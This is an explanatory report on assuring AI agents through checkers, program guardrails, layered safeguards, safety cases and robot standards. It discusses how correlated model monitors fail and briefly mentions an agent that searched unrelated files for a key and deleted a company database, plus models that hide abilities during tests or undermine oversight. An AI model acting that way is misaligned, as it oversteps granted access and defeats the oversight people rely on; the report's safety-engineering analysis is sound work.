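If two checkers each miss 1 percent of bad emails and share just one in a hundred of those misses, about twice as many bad emails get through as if their misses were independent. Adding more checkers of the same kind does almost nothing to reduce shared misses. If all the checkers share a tenth of their misses, about 0.1 percent of bad emails get through, whether there are three checkers or thirty.

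Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. On another set, with 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance. Two models with no publicly known connection chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

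The 60 percent figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The table depends on how often both are wrong, so the figure can't go straight into its six-tenths row. Kim and colleagues also tested checking directly. When they used one model to mark another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was often larger when both models came from the same company.

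Buying the checker from a different developer should help, but less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but that more accurate models also made more similar errors even after accounting for those factors. The most accurate checkers on the market may therefore also be the most likely to share the agent's mistakes.

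*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) comes closer to the quantity needed for the table. Its experiments paired 15 openly available models and had them judge claims, some of them false. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3 percent of the false claims, and the correlation between their errors was 0.25. Probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, reduced this rate to 9.1 percent. The reduction came from greater accuracy, as the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' written answers.

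With a correlation of only 0.25, two checkers that each missed 1 percent of bad emails would both miss about 0.26 percent, 26 times what independence predicts. Nobody has shown that the correlation would be 0.25 for checkers that good, since the models in the experiments missed far more than 1 percent. The correlation could be higher, because easy mistakes are the first to disappear as models improve, and the hard ones that remain may be hard for every model.

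The company can't easily find out whether its own two checkers fail independently. To show that they jointly miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 bad emails, it would have to pass about 30,000 bad emails through both without a joint miss. If it can do that, it has measured the joint rate directly and doesn't need to assume independence. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers can't validate independence between such components, so a safety argument shouldn't rest on it.

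### Guards that don't need the model's judgement

Engineers in aviation and robotics avoid this problem by making the checker a different kind of system from the one it checks. Some F-16 fighters carry a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When a crash is seconds away and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It is much simpler than a pilot, and its response doesn't depend on why the aircraft is diving. The palletising cell's gate switch is simpler still. Both prevent a particular outcome and leave everything else to the complex component.

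Bloomfield and Rushby base their approach on guards of this kind. Classical assurance requires near-complete understanding of every critical component, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore place as little trust as possible in the learned parts and surround them with a hierarchy of simpler systems, some of them conventional programs that engineers can assure to a high standard. For example, a geofence keeps a vehicle inside a permitted area and needs little more than the vehicle's position and a map. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, complain that attention has moved from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and argue for reversing that shift. Safety training doesn't count as a guard in this sense, because whatever causes the model to fail may also disable the safe behavior it was trained to show.

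Inspecting a guard also lets engineers limit the estimated risk that it and the agent fail together, without assuming that their failures are independent. Two models may fail on the same email, but a program with no faults won't fail on any. Suppose the agent tries to send a customer list to a stranger in 1 job out of 100, and engineers who have read and tested the recipient check put the chance that it contains any fault at 1 in 1,000. The probability that a given job sends the list to a stranger is then at most 1 in 100,000. The weak point is the 1 in 1,000 figure, which is the engineers' judgement about a short program. The rule itself could also be wrong, for instance if it counts a former customer's address as one on file.

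This approach is harder when a guard must perceive something before it can act, as many must. A guard that has to tell a pedestrian from a shadow needs machine learning, which gives it the weaknesses it was meant to cover. One remedy Bloomfield and Rushby discuss is the micro-ODD, a small slice of an operational design domain. A component may be hard to vouch for on roads in general but easier to vouch for on an empty motorway in daylight.

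For the operations agent, one such slice could be address changes in which the search finds exactly one customer, the account number in the email matches the record, and the new address is in the same delivery area. The harness can test all three conditions and send every other case to an employee. Dividing 3,000 clean test runs evenly among ten slices leaves 300 for each, which raises the bound on each slice's failure rate from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. But the tests in a narrow slice resemble its real cases much more closely, and for routine work I expect that to matter more than the weaker bound.

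The University of York's *AI Guardrails* (2024) suggests that the popular idea of a guardrail may be too simple, and draws on safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. One is to treat guardrails as layers of protection, a method from the process industries in which each layer stops some of what the previous one let through. If the agent chooses the wrong customer in 1 percent of 7,500 jobs a year, it makes 75 mistakes. A harness check on account numbers that catches 90 percent leaves 7 or 8, and an employee who catches 60 percent of those leaves 3.

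Multiplying the layers' failure rates works only if the layers fail for different reasons. When a customer writes somebody else's account number by mistake, the agent, the harness and the employee all compare the record with the same wrong number. If that happens ten times a year, about ten wrong changes get through. Another layer that reads the same email won't catch them, but a phone call to the customer might.

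### Program checks on an agent's tool calls

Hong and colleagues tested guards of this kind, which they call symbolic guardrails, on language model agents. An ordinary program runs these checks by fixed logic, rather than a second model judging whether an action looks safe. Before an airline agent cancels a ticket, for example, the program checks that the ticket belongs to the customer who asked. Other checks block every tool until the user has logged in, or show the user a confirmation message that the model can't reword.

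A program can enforce only rules that somebody has written down. Of the 80 agent safety benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 61 percent gave the agent no safety rules, and 24 percent gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Five had general rules that a program could verify, and all five were for agents with a defined job. This is good evidence for the engineers who want a defined context first, although benchmarks reflect researchers' interests more than companies' practice.

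They then went through the rules for three agents with defined jobs: the airline agent, the in-car assistant and the medical records assistant. Programs could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74 percent, and all but five of those needed only simple checks. The share ranged from 17 of 18 rules for the in-car assistant to 34 of 57 for the medical records assistant. The medical figure is the least certain because the original benchmark had no rules for that agent and a language model wrote them.

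With the checks in place, no run broke an enforceable rule, but this isn't an experimental finding, because the program rejects any call that would break one. The checks also didn't make the agents less useful. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o completed 48 percent with the checks and 36 percent without them, while GPT-5 went from 68 to 70 percent. GPT-5 also rose from 59 to 72 percent on the car tasks and from 59 to 67 on medical records, and only these two gains were statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that the checks help because a rejected call returns an error message explaining what was wrong, and the agent then tries something better.

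Some of these checks depend on the agent more than a gate switch depends on a robot. To verify who owns a ticket, the program needs the customer's identity, and in the experiments the agent supplied it as an extra detail in the tool call. Six of the 16 airline tools and six of the eight medical tools needed such additions. An agent that supplied the ticket owner's identity instead of the caller's would pass the check and cancel a stranger's flight. A company can prevent this by taking the identity from the login, which the model can't change.

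The remaining 26 percent of rules were about things like tone, made-up information, the order of a conversation and common sense. Engineers can sometimes replace such a rule with a stricter one that a program can enforce. For instance, the airline agent mustn't offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues consider blocking the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation". A program can check that easily, but the tool would stay blocked for a customer who only writes "I want my money back".

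### Are three layers necessary?

Bensalem and colleagues make a much stronger claim about safeguards, arguing that any adequate design must have at least three separately certified layers because the information needed for each kind of check becomes available at a different time. In their example, a language model directs a care robot, and a caregiver asks the robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, bring water where needed and disturb nobody who is resting.

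The *user layer* checks the plan against the request, the rules and ethical limits before the robot observes anything. It would reject a plan that sends the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on. The *operational layer* then uses the sensors to decide whether the robot is inside its ODD, and blocks the visit to room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. While the robot moves, the *functional layer* limits its speed and force and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor. Each layer has a contract that guarantees, with a stated probability, that the layer will work correctly if the one before it has.

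The robot counts as safe only if all three layers hold, so the layers don't back each other up as two email checkers do. The proposal's sample values are 0.95 for the user layer, 0.90 for the operational layer and 0.92 for the functional layer, so they fail in 5, 10 and 8 percent of runs. In the worst case these failures never coincide and make 23 percent of runs unsafe, so the probability of a safe run is at least 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77.

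If the failures were independent, the result would be 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92, or about 0.787. Bensalem and colleagues hope for a higher figure, because the user layer may remove plans that would have caused failures in later layers. If the operational layer succeeds in 94 percent of the runs that pass the user layer, and the functional layer in 96 percent of those that pass both, the product is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.857. Even then, about one run in seven is unsafe. The values are only illustrative, but they show how quickly the overall success rate falls when every layer must succeed. Raising the worst-case floor to 0.999 would require each layer to fail in at most 1 run in 3,000, and showing that would take about 9,000 trials per layer without a failure.

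Shared causes of failure weaken redundant checkers, but here they make the total look better for given individual failure rates, because two layers that fail in the same run spoil one run instead of two. Bensalem and colleagues warn about this, but one of their formulas is wrong. They add the overlaps between pairs of layers to the floor and present the result, 0.830, as a lower bound. Their exact calculation from the same values gives 0.826, which is below that supposed bound. The result is too high because the formula leaves out runs in which all three layers fail. The simple floor of 0.77 is still valid.

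The proof that three layers are necessary assumes that a system must decide whether a plan is permitted before it observes the world, because physical actions often can't be undone. It also assumes that the system can judge whether conditions are suitable only after observing them, and whether a movement is safe only while it is happening. Any design with fewer than three layers, the argument goes, either violates one of these premises or still contains all three layers inside one component.

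The second half of that conclusion makes the claim very hard to refute, because Bensalem and colleagues would count a single checker that did everything as three layers with hidden boundaries. They make a fair practical point that assessors can't examine stages separately when nobody has marked where one ends. That is a reason to document the stages, but it doesn't show that a simpler design would be less safe.

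The premises also fit the operations agent badly. Whether it may change "Halvorsen's address" depends on which Halvorsen the request means, and nobody can tell before the database search, so the permission check can't always come before observation. The harness can also often prepare a change and save it only after comparing it with the rules and the current record. The reason for the first premise doesn't hold for such changes, though it does hold for emails, which can't be recalled.

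The third layer, which controls physical movement many times a second, has no direct counterpart in an office. The nearest thing might be a running count of emails sent or records changed over a whole job. A company could reasonably build that as a separate layer or put it in the same program as the other checks. A more modest rule does carry over from the proposal, which is that a check belongs at the point where the information it needs exists. A check for duplicate names has to follow the search, and a check on recipients has to come just before sending.

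### What a safeguard can check

Simple safeguards work well on properties that a program can look up or count. They work badly where someone has to understand the content.

| What the agent produces | What a simple safeguard can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| A refund | The amount, whether the customer paid that much, and whether the order has already had a refund | Whether the complaint is justified |
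| An email answering a technical question | The recipient, the attachments and the number of emails sent that hour | Whether the advice about the photocopier is correct |
| A new program | Which files it can open, how long it may run and whether it passes the existing tests | Whether it does what the employee wanted in cases the tests don't cover |
| A summary of a contract | Its length, and whether every quotation appears in the contract | Whether it leaves out the clause that matters |

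Where the middle column covers the serious harm, the company may not need to know the agent's failure rate. If the harness limits refunds to 50 euros each and 30 a day, the agent can lose at most 1,500 euros a day, even if every refund is a mistake. The company can decide whether it could bear that loss until someone noticed the problem. Then only the limits, which are a few lines of ordinary code, need the kind of assurance engineers give a gate switch.

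An email can pass checks on its recipient, format and timing and still wrongly tell a customer that it is safe to open a photocopier's high-voltage cover. A second model might catch the error, but it may make the same mistake. A company that uses an agent to give this kind of advice has to either test it on thousands of realistic questions, repeating the tests whenever the model changes, or have a technician read the answers before they go out. It could also have the agent send only passages from the manufacturer's manual. A program can verify that the wording matches the manual, but not that the agent chose the right passage.

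## Does the safety case carry over, and who is able to write it?

The rental company might have a reviewed harness, 3,000 clean test runs, a complete log and a working stop mechanism. None of these shows by itself that the agent is safe enough to change customers' addresses. Makers of self-driving vehicles combine such evidence into one structured argument, called a safety case. The rental company could write one for its agent, but some of the evidence it would need is held by the model's developer.

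### Claim, context, argument and evidence

For the palletising cell, one *claim* is that the moving arm can't hit anyone who comes in through the gate. The *context* is the declared job and the trained adults who work there. The *evidence* is the measured stopping time of 0.8 seconds. The *argument* is that a person walks about 1.3 metres in that time and the gate is 2 metres from the arm's reach, so the arm stops before they can reach it. If the gate were only 1 metre away, the same stopping time would be dangerous.

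Engineers split large claims into subclaims until each is small enough to support with evidence. They often draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which puts the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence that about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation by 2014.

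The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a fire at the Windscale site in 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as part of a change in how regulators worked. The regulator set the goal, and the operator, who knew the plant better, decided how to reach it and argued that it had done so. Offshore oil, railways and high-rise housing adopted safety cases later, each after a disaster.

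### How UL 4600 uses a safety case

UL 4600 requires manufacturers to write a safety case and gives assessors criteria for judging it. "We're not standardizing the product," its lead technical contributor, Phil Koopman, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. "We're standardizing the safety case." Most of the first edition's 281 pages are lists of prompts about things that could matter, from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre marks on a freshly paved black road. UL grades the prompts from mandatory to recommended, and manufacturers can skip topics that don't apply to their vehicle. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), the first edition, requires a few specific documents, such as a hazard log, but accepts any reasonable method of finding hazards.

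The manufacturer's safety case has to cover everything in what UL calls the "item", which includes any infrastructure, services and support processes that affect the vehicle's safety. Under this rule, the operations agent's safety case would have to cover the model, the developer's servers and the systems behind the tools. The rental company couldn't leave the model out just because somebody else owns it.

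UL chose this approach because in 2020 the industry had not settled on a technology or a way of testing it. A fixed test depends on a guess about how the product works and how it will fail. A test of laser sensors is useless for a car that has only cameras. A list of 500 hostile emails would go out of date even faster, because developers could train on it once it was public. It would also reveal little about an agent with a tool that the list's compilers didn't know about. With a safety case, the company can change its tests as the product changes, but it has to explain how they relate to the harm.

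Writing out the argument also exposes gaps. UL Standards & Engagement describes a simple example for avoiding pedestrians, in which the vehicle will "maneuver around detected pedestrians" and stop if it can't. A reviewer who reads the word "detected" will ask about pedestrians the vehicle doesn't detect, a question that a pass mark from a test track wouldn't prompt.

This flexibility lets two companies conform to UL 4600 while accepting very different risks, because the standard has no pass mark. Assessors also need more judgement than they would for a fixed test. For familiar aspects of a system, such as how quickly a stop takes effect, a fixed test is still better, and its result can go into the safety case as evidence.

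### A short safety case for the operations agent

Suppose the rental company limits the agent to changing customers' addresses, and its main claim is that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the agent's jobs harm a customer or the company. The context is thirty requests a day from employees, one address change per job, a standard confirmation to the email address on file, and one named version of the model. Four subclaims might support the main claim.

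| Subclaim | Argument | Evidence the company can collect | Evidence that is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely changes the wrong customer's record | The harness sends every search with two matches to an employee, and tests cover the other cases | A code review of the harness and 3,000 clean test runs | A reason to believe that next month's requests will resemble the tests |
| A hostile email can't get customer data or equipment out of the company | The harness fills in every recipient, and a dispatcher phones the old number before the first delivery to a new address | An inspection of the recipient check, and the dispatcher's records | How often a well-prepared thief gets past the phone call |
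| The company can stop the agent and undo its changes | A stop cancels the agent's access, and the database keeps the old addresses | Results of stop drills and trial restorations | Assurance that the agent can't find a key that nobody has listed |
| The model in use behaves like the one the company tested | The harness requests one version by name and logs it | The name in each log entry, and regular repeats of old tests | The developer's record of what it has changed behind that name |

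Even this short version shows that the company has to run more tests or make a weaker claim. The 3,000 clean runs only just support a rate of 1 in 1,000 for choosing the wrong customer. That rate uses up the whole allowance in the main claim, leaving none for fraud or any other failure.

The subclaims about hostile email and stopping the agent depend mostly on ordinary software and people, so the company can produce nearly all the evidence itself. The subclaim about the model's version is the hardest to support, and the one about choosing the right customer depends on it. If the developer has changed the model, the 3,000 runs are evidence about a system that is no longer in use.

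An assessor would also ask whether four subclaims are enough. Habli and colleagues recommend adding a separate *confidence argument* at such points, for example to show that the analysts have found all the hazardous scenarios. The company could describe its guideword analysis there, because the agent's job is narrow enough for the analysts to finish. Nobody could write the confidence argument for an agent that does whatever routine office work it is given.

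### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues at the University of York designed the BIG argument, a template for an entire AI safety case. The argument is meant to be balanced (weighing safety against other values such as privacy and fairness), integrated (combining technical and social questions) and grounded (in established safety practice).

The template's top layer is an ethical argument about who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. The template treats it as unacceptable for a group to bear risk and get no benefit. Below this, a system argument covers the hazards of the whole product in its setting, including what happens when the product operates outside the conditions it was designed for. The bottom layer contains arguments about the AI models inside the product, with one pattern for models trained for a specific purpose and another for general-purpose models.

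A sepsis example shows how the layers connect for a purpose-specific model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the model recommended doses of a drug that raises blood pressure. A sudden large change in dose can harm the patient. The model recommended such a change in 35 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers added a penalty for large changes to the training objective, gave the model information about the relative change in dose, and retrained it, which reduced the figure to 8 percent. They could trace the hazard to the training objective and change the objective. The rental company can't do this when its agent picks the wrong Halvorsen, because the developer controls the training.

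For general-purpose models, the York template starts from the claim that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. For each dangerous capability, the developer argues either that the model can't cause such an outcome or that controls reduce the risk. Whoever writes the argument must define "unacceptable outcomes" explicitly.

Habli and colleagues don't regard that argument as proof that a product is safe. They think a general-purpose model can't cause harm on its own. For instance, a model that explains how to make a biological weapon contributes to harm only if someone wants to use the knowledge and has the necessary materials. But some behaviours, such as hiding abilities during tests or undermining oversight, concern them in any context. They want developers to establish with high confidence that a model doesn't behave this way, and to assess the safety risk as soon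 as someone has decided how the model will be used.

This is a sensible division of work, and it gives both the model's developer and the company that uses the model something definite to argue. But the link between the two arguments is weak. Evidence that a model doesn't undermine oversight is useful, yet it hardly changes the estimate of how often the agent will update the wrong record. The general-purpose pattern is also the least developed part of the template. Habli and colleagues adapted it from a 2024 proposal by Clymer and colleagues, and they acknowledge that research on such arguments is at an early stage and hasn't yet been independently scrutinized.

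### Criticism of the safety cases that AI developers write

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published sketches of how to write them. Feakins and colleagues argue that this work uses the name and reputation of safety cases but leaves out much of the method. Habli co-wrote both this critique and the BIG argument, so the two are not independent.

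Feakins and colleagues mainly complain that much of the work on AI safety cases starts too late. In established practice, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service. Much of the work on AI starts when the model is finished, to decide whether it is safe to release. They compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests.

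Feakins and colleagues also object to how some of the arguments are built. One template supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack with evidence alone, and no argument connects the two. This is like the robot's integrator giving "0.8 seconds" as the only support for "nobody will get hurt". Clymer and colleagues restrict their analysis to catastrophes, which they define as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that size. The deletion of PocketOS's database would fall far below that threshold.

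The developers' side has a partial answer. Clymer and colleagues deliberately limited their framework to deployment decisions, and wrote that it could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. Researchers at the AI Security Institute mention steps during development, though Feakins and colleagues find the detail minimal. The BIG argument itself provides a stronger defence. If some capabilities are dangerous in any context, a developer has good reason to argue about those capabilities first, before anyone knows where the model will be used. A developer also can't analyse the hazards in thousands of customers' offices.

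That defence is stronger for the narrow list of hazards than for the late start, because decisions in training affect what later evidence is worth. A developer who began the safety case at release could rely on a model's written reasoning without mentioning a training accident like the one Google disclosed, which made such reasoning less informative. But Feakins and colleagues haven't shown that a developer could complete the fuller version they want. Their example covers two hazards, deceptive behaviour and help with weapons of mass destruction, and takes its evidence from published research rather than from a particular model.

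Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who writes for Redwood Research, objects to safety cases for advanced AI altogether. Greenblatt thinks they make people reason worse and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence about risk. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant for collecting such evidence throughout development.

### Who holds the evidence

The robot standard, ISO 10218, already divides safety work between companies. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* summarises part 1 as being for manufacturers and part 2 as being for system integrators. ISO makes the manufacturer responsible for a safe basic design and for supplying the information others need to use the robot. It covers the integrator's work from design through to disposal. A company's duties depend on the work it does rather than on its type. Machine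 Design warns customers who buy the equipment and assemble it themselves that part 2 applies to them.

An agent involves at least four parties, and each has a rough counterpart in the robot cell.

| Robot cell | Agent | Evidence this party holds | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot manufacturer | Model developer | Training data, parameters and internal tests | Each customer's tasks, tools and permissions |
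| Integrator | Agent builder | The harness, the standing instructions and tests of the assembled agent | Training data and parameters |
| Gripper supplier | Tool provider, such as a cloud company | What each command does and which keys allow it | Why the agent sent a command |
| Warehouse | Deploying organisation | Real requests, complaints and losses | The model's internals, and often the harness |

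The rental company built its own agent, so it is both the agent builder and the deploying organisation. A company that buys a finished agent has only the evidence in the last row.

The first difference is in the information that the manufacturer passes on. A robot's integrator doesn't normally see the source code of the arm's controller either, but doesn't need it. A few numbers, such as the maximum load and the stopping time, describe most of what matters, and opening the safety gate cuts the power whatever the controller does. A model has no comparable data sheet. Its developer can publish how often planted instructions divert it, but that rate changes with the harness, the tools and the kind of text the agent reads.

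ISO expects a robot's integrator to foresee misuse, and this is harder for the builder of a language model agent for the same reason. PocketOS's agent, for example, searched unrelated files for a key. To foresee that, the builder needs to know about tendencies the model acquired in training, which the model's developer is much better placed to find.

The model can also change after the agent is in use. An installed robot arm is the same arm the next day, but a model runs on its developer's servers, and the developer can replace it or alter the filters around it. The customer may not choose the model, either. Staufer, Feng and colleagues report in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) that HubSpot's Breeze, a product businesses use to build their own agents, selects the model automatically. In their account, the platform can't anticipate every use and the business can't inspect the model, so neither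 fully controls the resulting agent.

Tool providers fit the comparison with robotics least well. A supplier of robot grippers sells to an integrator who can ask for test results, but an agent with a browser may act on websites whose owners have no relationship with the agent's developer and never agreed to be part of a safety case.

A company such as OpenAI, which makes and runs both the model and the harness of ChatGPT Agent, can write more of the safety case than most. But even OpenAI doesn't know what the next customer will ask for. Only the rental company can write the whole argument for the operations agent, and it can do so convincingly only where the harness or a person prevents the harm. Where the argument depends on the model's judgement, the rental company needs evidence from the developer.

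### What agent developers disclose

Staufer and colleagues provide the best measure of how much of that evidence is public. They looked for 45 facts about each of 30 widely used general-purpose agents, as of 31 December 2025. They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17 percent). Of the 240 entries on safety and evaluation, eight per agent, 135 (56 percent) had no public information.

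The gap was widest for enterprise agents, the products that a business like the rental company would buy. Information was missing for 66 percent of their safety entries, compared with 60 percent for browser agents and 44 percent for chat agents. Claude Code was the only product with information for all eight entries, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information for one.

| What a buyer would want for a safety case | Agents with public information, out of 30 |
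|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Isolation from the rest of the computer | 9 |
| Defences against planted instructions | 7 |
| The developer's own safety results | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not only its model | 4 |
| Testing by an outside party | 3 |

Nine of the 30 agents had published results on capability benchmarks. According to the AI Agent Index website, only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent.

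These are counts of documents, and Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. A developer may have done careful work and kept it private, but a buyer can't use private work to write a safety case. Some developers may also have published more during 2026. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four companies made substantive comments.

Almost all of the agents relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A weakness in one model is therefore a problem for many products, but good evidence from these three developers would help nearly every agent builder. Without publishing their training data, the developers could promise to keep a named version unchanged for a stated period, give notice before withdrawing it, and report tests on tasks like those their customers run.

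### Safety cases as persuasive documents

People usually write a safety case because they want to put a product into use, so they have a motive to make it convincing. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that approves a decision somebody has already made. The best-known warning about this is the official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that critics have found no robust evidence that the approach works as a form of regulation, and that industries adopt it largely because it seems reasonable. The risk of paper safety is probably greater for agents, since a language model can write a fluent safety case within minutes, whether or not the evidence supports it.

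Defenders reply that independent reviewers will find the weak points, but how much this helps depends on who the reviewers are. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, the assessor may work for the manufacturer and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm. The assessor reports only how far the safety case meets the standard, and the manufacturer doesn't have to show the safety case to anyone else.

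US lawmakers may not add much outside checking of safety cases. The bill described in Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* would require safety cases for automated trucks and buses and have manufacturers certify their own compliance. Smart Cities Dive reports that a draft House bill on automated driving would also allow self-certification, although carmakers would have to submit the safety case to the federal road safety agency.

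Confidential review could still help with agents. An outside assessor could examine a developer's training records and internal tests under a duty of secrecy, then confirm specific claims to customers, such as that the developer hasn't altered a named version. The rental company would then have independent confirmation of those claims without seeing the records.

The other check is operating data. UL 4600 includes safety performance indicators, which are measurements a company uses to test whether the claims in its safety case still hold. The third edition defines one form of them more precisely. For the operations agent, one indicator could be the number of customers who report a wrong address. The agent does about 630 jobs a month. If it made fewer than 1 harmful mistake in 1,000 jobs, four or more reports in one month would happen by chance less than once in 250 months. After such a month,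 the company should stop believing its main claim, even if the argument for it was good.

Operating data is less useful for rare disasters, because the company would probably go a year without leaking its customer list even if the risk were far too high. It also misses mistakes that nobody reports. The company could phone 50 randomly chosen customers a month to check the addresses the agent had changed. A year of calls without an error would put the upper limit on the error rate at 0.5 percent, which is still five times the rate in the claim.

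## Is the missing body the problem, or the general-purpose model?

The palletising robot's integrator can measure the arm, time it and put a fence around it, but nobody can do that with the operations agent. The lack of a body therefore looks like the obvious reason robot standards fit agents badly. Some robots now run on general-purpose models too, which makes it possible to test this explanation. If the missing body were the whole problem, the standards should still fit those robots.

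### How a general-purpose model moves a robot

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robotics*, describe a robot that has to put a cup in a closed cabinet. In one design, a language model writes the plan: open the cabinet, pick up the cup, put it inside. Each step calls a skill that engineers have built or trained beforehand. Conventional software then finds a path for the arm, and a controller regulates the grip. This design is much like the operations agent, except that the model calls skills instead of an email program and a database.

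In another design, a *vision-language-action model* takes in camera images and the instruction and outputs the movements directly. RT-2, an early example, represents movements as tokens, so it produces a gripper movement the same way a language model produces a word. The robot makes a short movement, takes a new image and runs the model again. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reports that RT-2's developers ran 6,000 trials and found that it handled unfamiliar objects and instructions better.

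Even a model with no special training in robotics can direct a robot arm. Hu and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-6 Astra chose where the gripper should go and conventional software moved it there. Astra did best on simulated tasks that depended on understanding the request, and worst on those that needed precise or dynamic motion.

### The palletising robot with a new controller

Suppose the warehouse replaces its stacking program with a vision-language-action model. An operator can now type "put the wet cartons beside the pallet". The original hazard analysis listed setting a carton down beside the pallet as an error, but this request makes it the task. The arm hasn't changed, but it no longer has a fixed function. There are also no lines of code that release the gripper, so an assessor can't inspect them.

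The assumption of a bounded environment still partly holds. The fence still keeps people out, but the model receives the camera image together with the operator's request, so it could in principle treat text printed on a carton as an instruction. An attacker would have to get a carton into the warehouse, which is slower and more expensive than sending an email.

The protection around the arm holds up much better. The gate switch cuts the power whatever the model outputs. The integrator measured the 0.8-second stopping time at full speed with a full load, so that is still the worst case unless the cartons get heavier.

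The analysis of thrown cartons needs more work because it assumed a release speed of 2 metres per second, at which cartons land short of the fence. If the arm can reach 4 metres per second and the model controls its speed, a carton could hit the fence 2 metres away. The integrator would have to test the fence against thrown cartons or add a separate monitor that limits the arm to 2 metres per second, and either measure would work without anyone understanding the model.

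### What ISO 10218 leaves out

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has many rules for such monitors but doesn't treat learned control as a subject of its own. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the 2011 edition. The design chapter of part 1 roughly tripled in length, with new requirements for cybersecurity and for software that limits the arm's motion. Learned control isn't among the changes the paper describes, and ISO's list of the main changes in part 1 doesn't mention AI.

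The *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026), by the standards organisation ASTM International and the government agency Enterprise Singapore, argues that the standard still mainly addresses pre-programmed robots and doesn't account for vision-language-action systems that keep learning after installation.

The omission matters less where safety functions, such as a speed monitor, are separate from the model. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) accordingly concludes that these models can't have unconstrained control of industrial robots and must work behind certified safety mechanisms and emergency stops.

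But some physical limits depend on what the robot is doing. For robots that may touch people, the 2025 edition limits force and pressure for 29 regions of the body, and integrators have to measure the contact. An arm pushing with 50 newtons exerts 5 newtons per square centimetre through a soft pad of 10 square centimetres, but 5,000 through the 1-square-millimetre tip of an awl. An integrator can measure the contact for one gripper and one kind of carton, but not for every object that somebody might ask a general-purpose robot to pick up.

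The new ISO edition reflects this dependence by not using the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be shown to be safe for working alongside people. Part 2 lists 22 kinds of task for the integrator to consider, from commissioning to disposal, up from 10. A robot that takes any request has no single application to assess, and a longer list of tasks doesn't solve that.

### New standards for humanoids and embodied AI

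Humanoid robots are general-purpose machines with awkward bodies. An IEEE study group examined what standards they would need. Its September 2025 report, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), calls humanoids "generalists by design" and says that most existing standards assume robots that are fixed in place or stand stably by themselves. The group organised its recommendations around classification, stability and interaction with people.

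It describes stability as the critical bottleneck. The average humanoid in its survey is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms. Cutting the power makes the palletising arm safe, but a walking robot has to balance actively and may fall on someone nearby if it loses power. A body can therefore also make an old safety requirement fail, even if the robot has only one job.

The study group's report isn't a standard. Oitzman (2025), in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*, reported that Prather expected the finished standards to take another 18 to 36 months, so they would be finished between March 2027 and September 2028.

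ISO is addressing the balancing problem in a draft standard, ISO 25785-1, which had reached the committee stage by mid-2026. It covers industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that could become unstable without power. It applies only in workplaces where the public has restricted access or none, and only to robots "used as intended" or misused in ways the manufacturer can foresee. The draft therefore relaxes the assumption about the robot's body but keeps the one about its job. A second part will cover applications. ISO (2026) also has a working draft of safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, which could help with machines that work in both factories and care homes.

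ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore pay more attention to the model. Based on a July 2025 workshop with more than 140 industry representatives, they identify five gaps in standards: data governance, AI safety and reliability, workplace safety, interoperability and certification. They say a learned controller that is 95 percent accurate in the laboratory often drops to 60 percent in the field, but cite no study for these figures.

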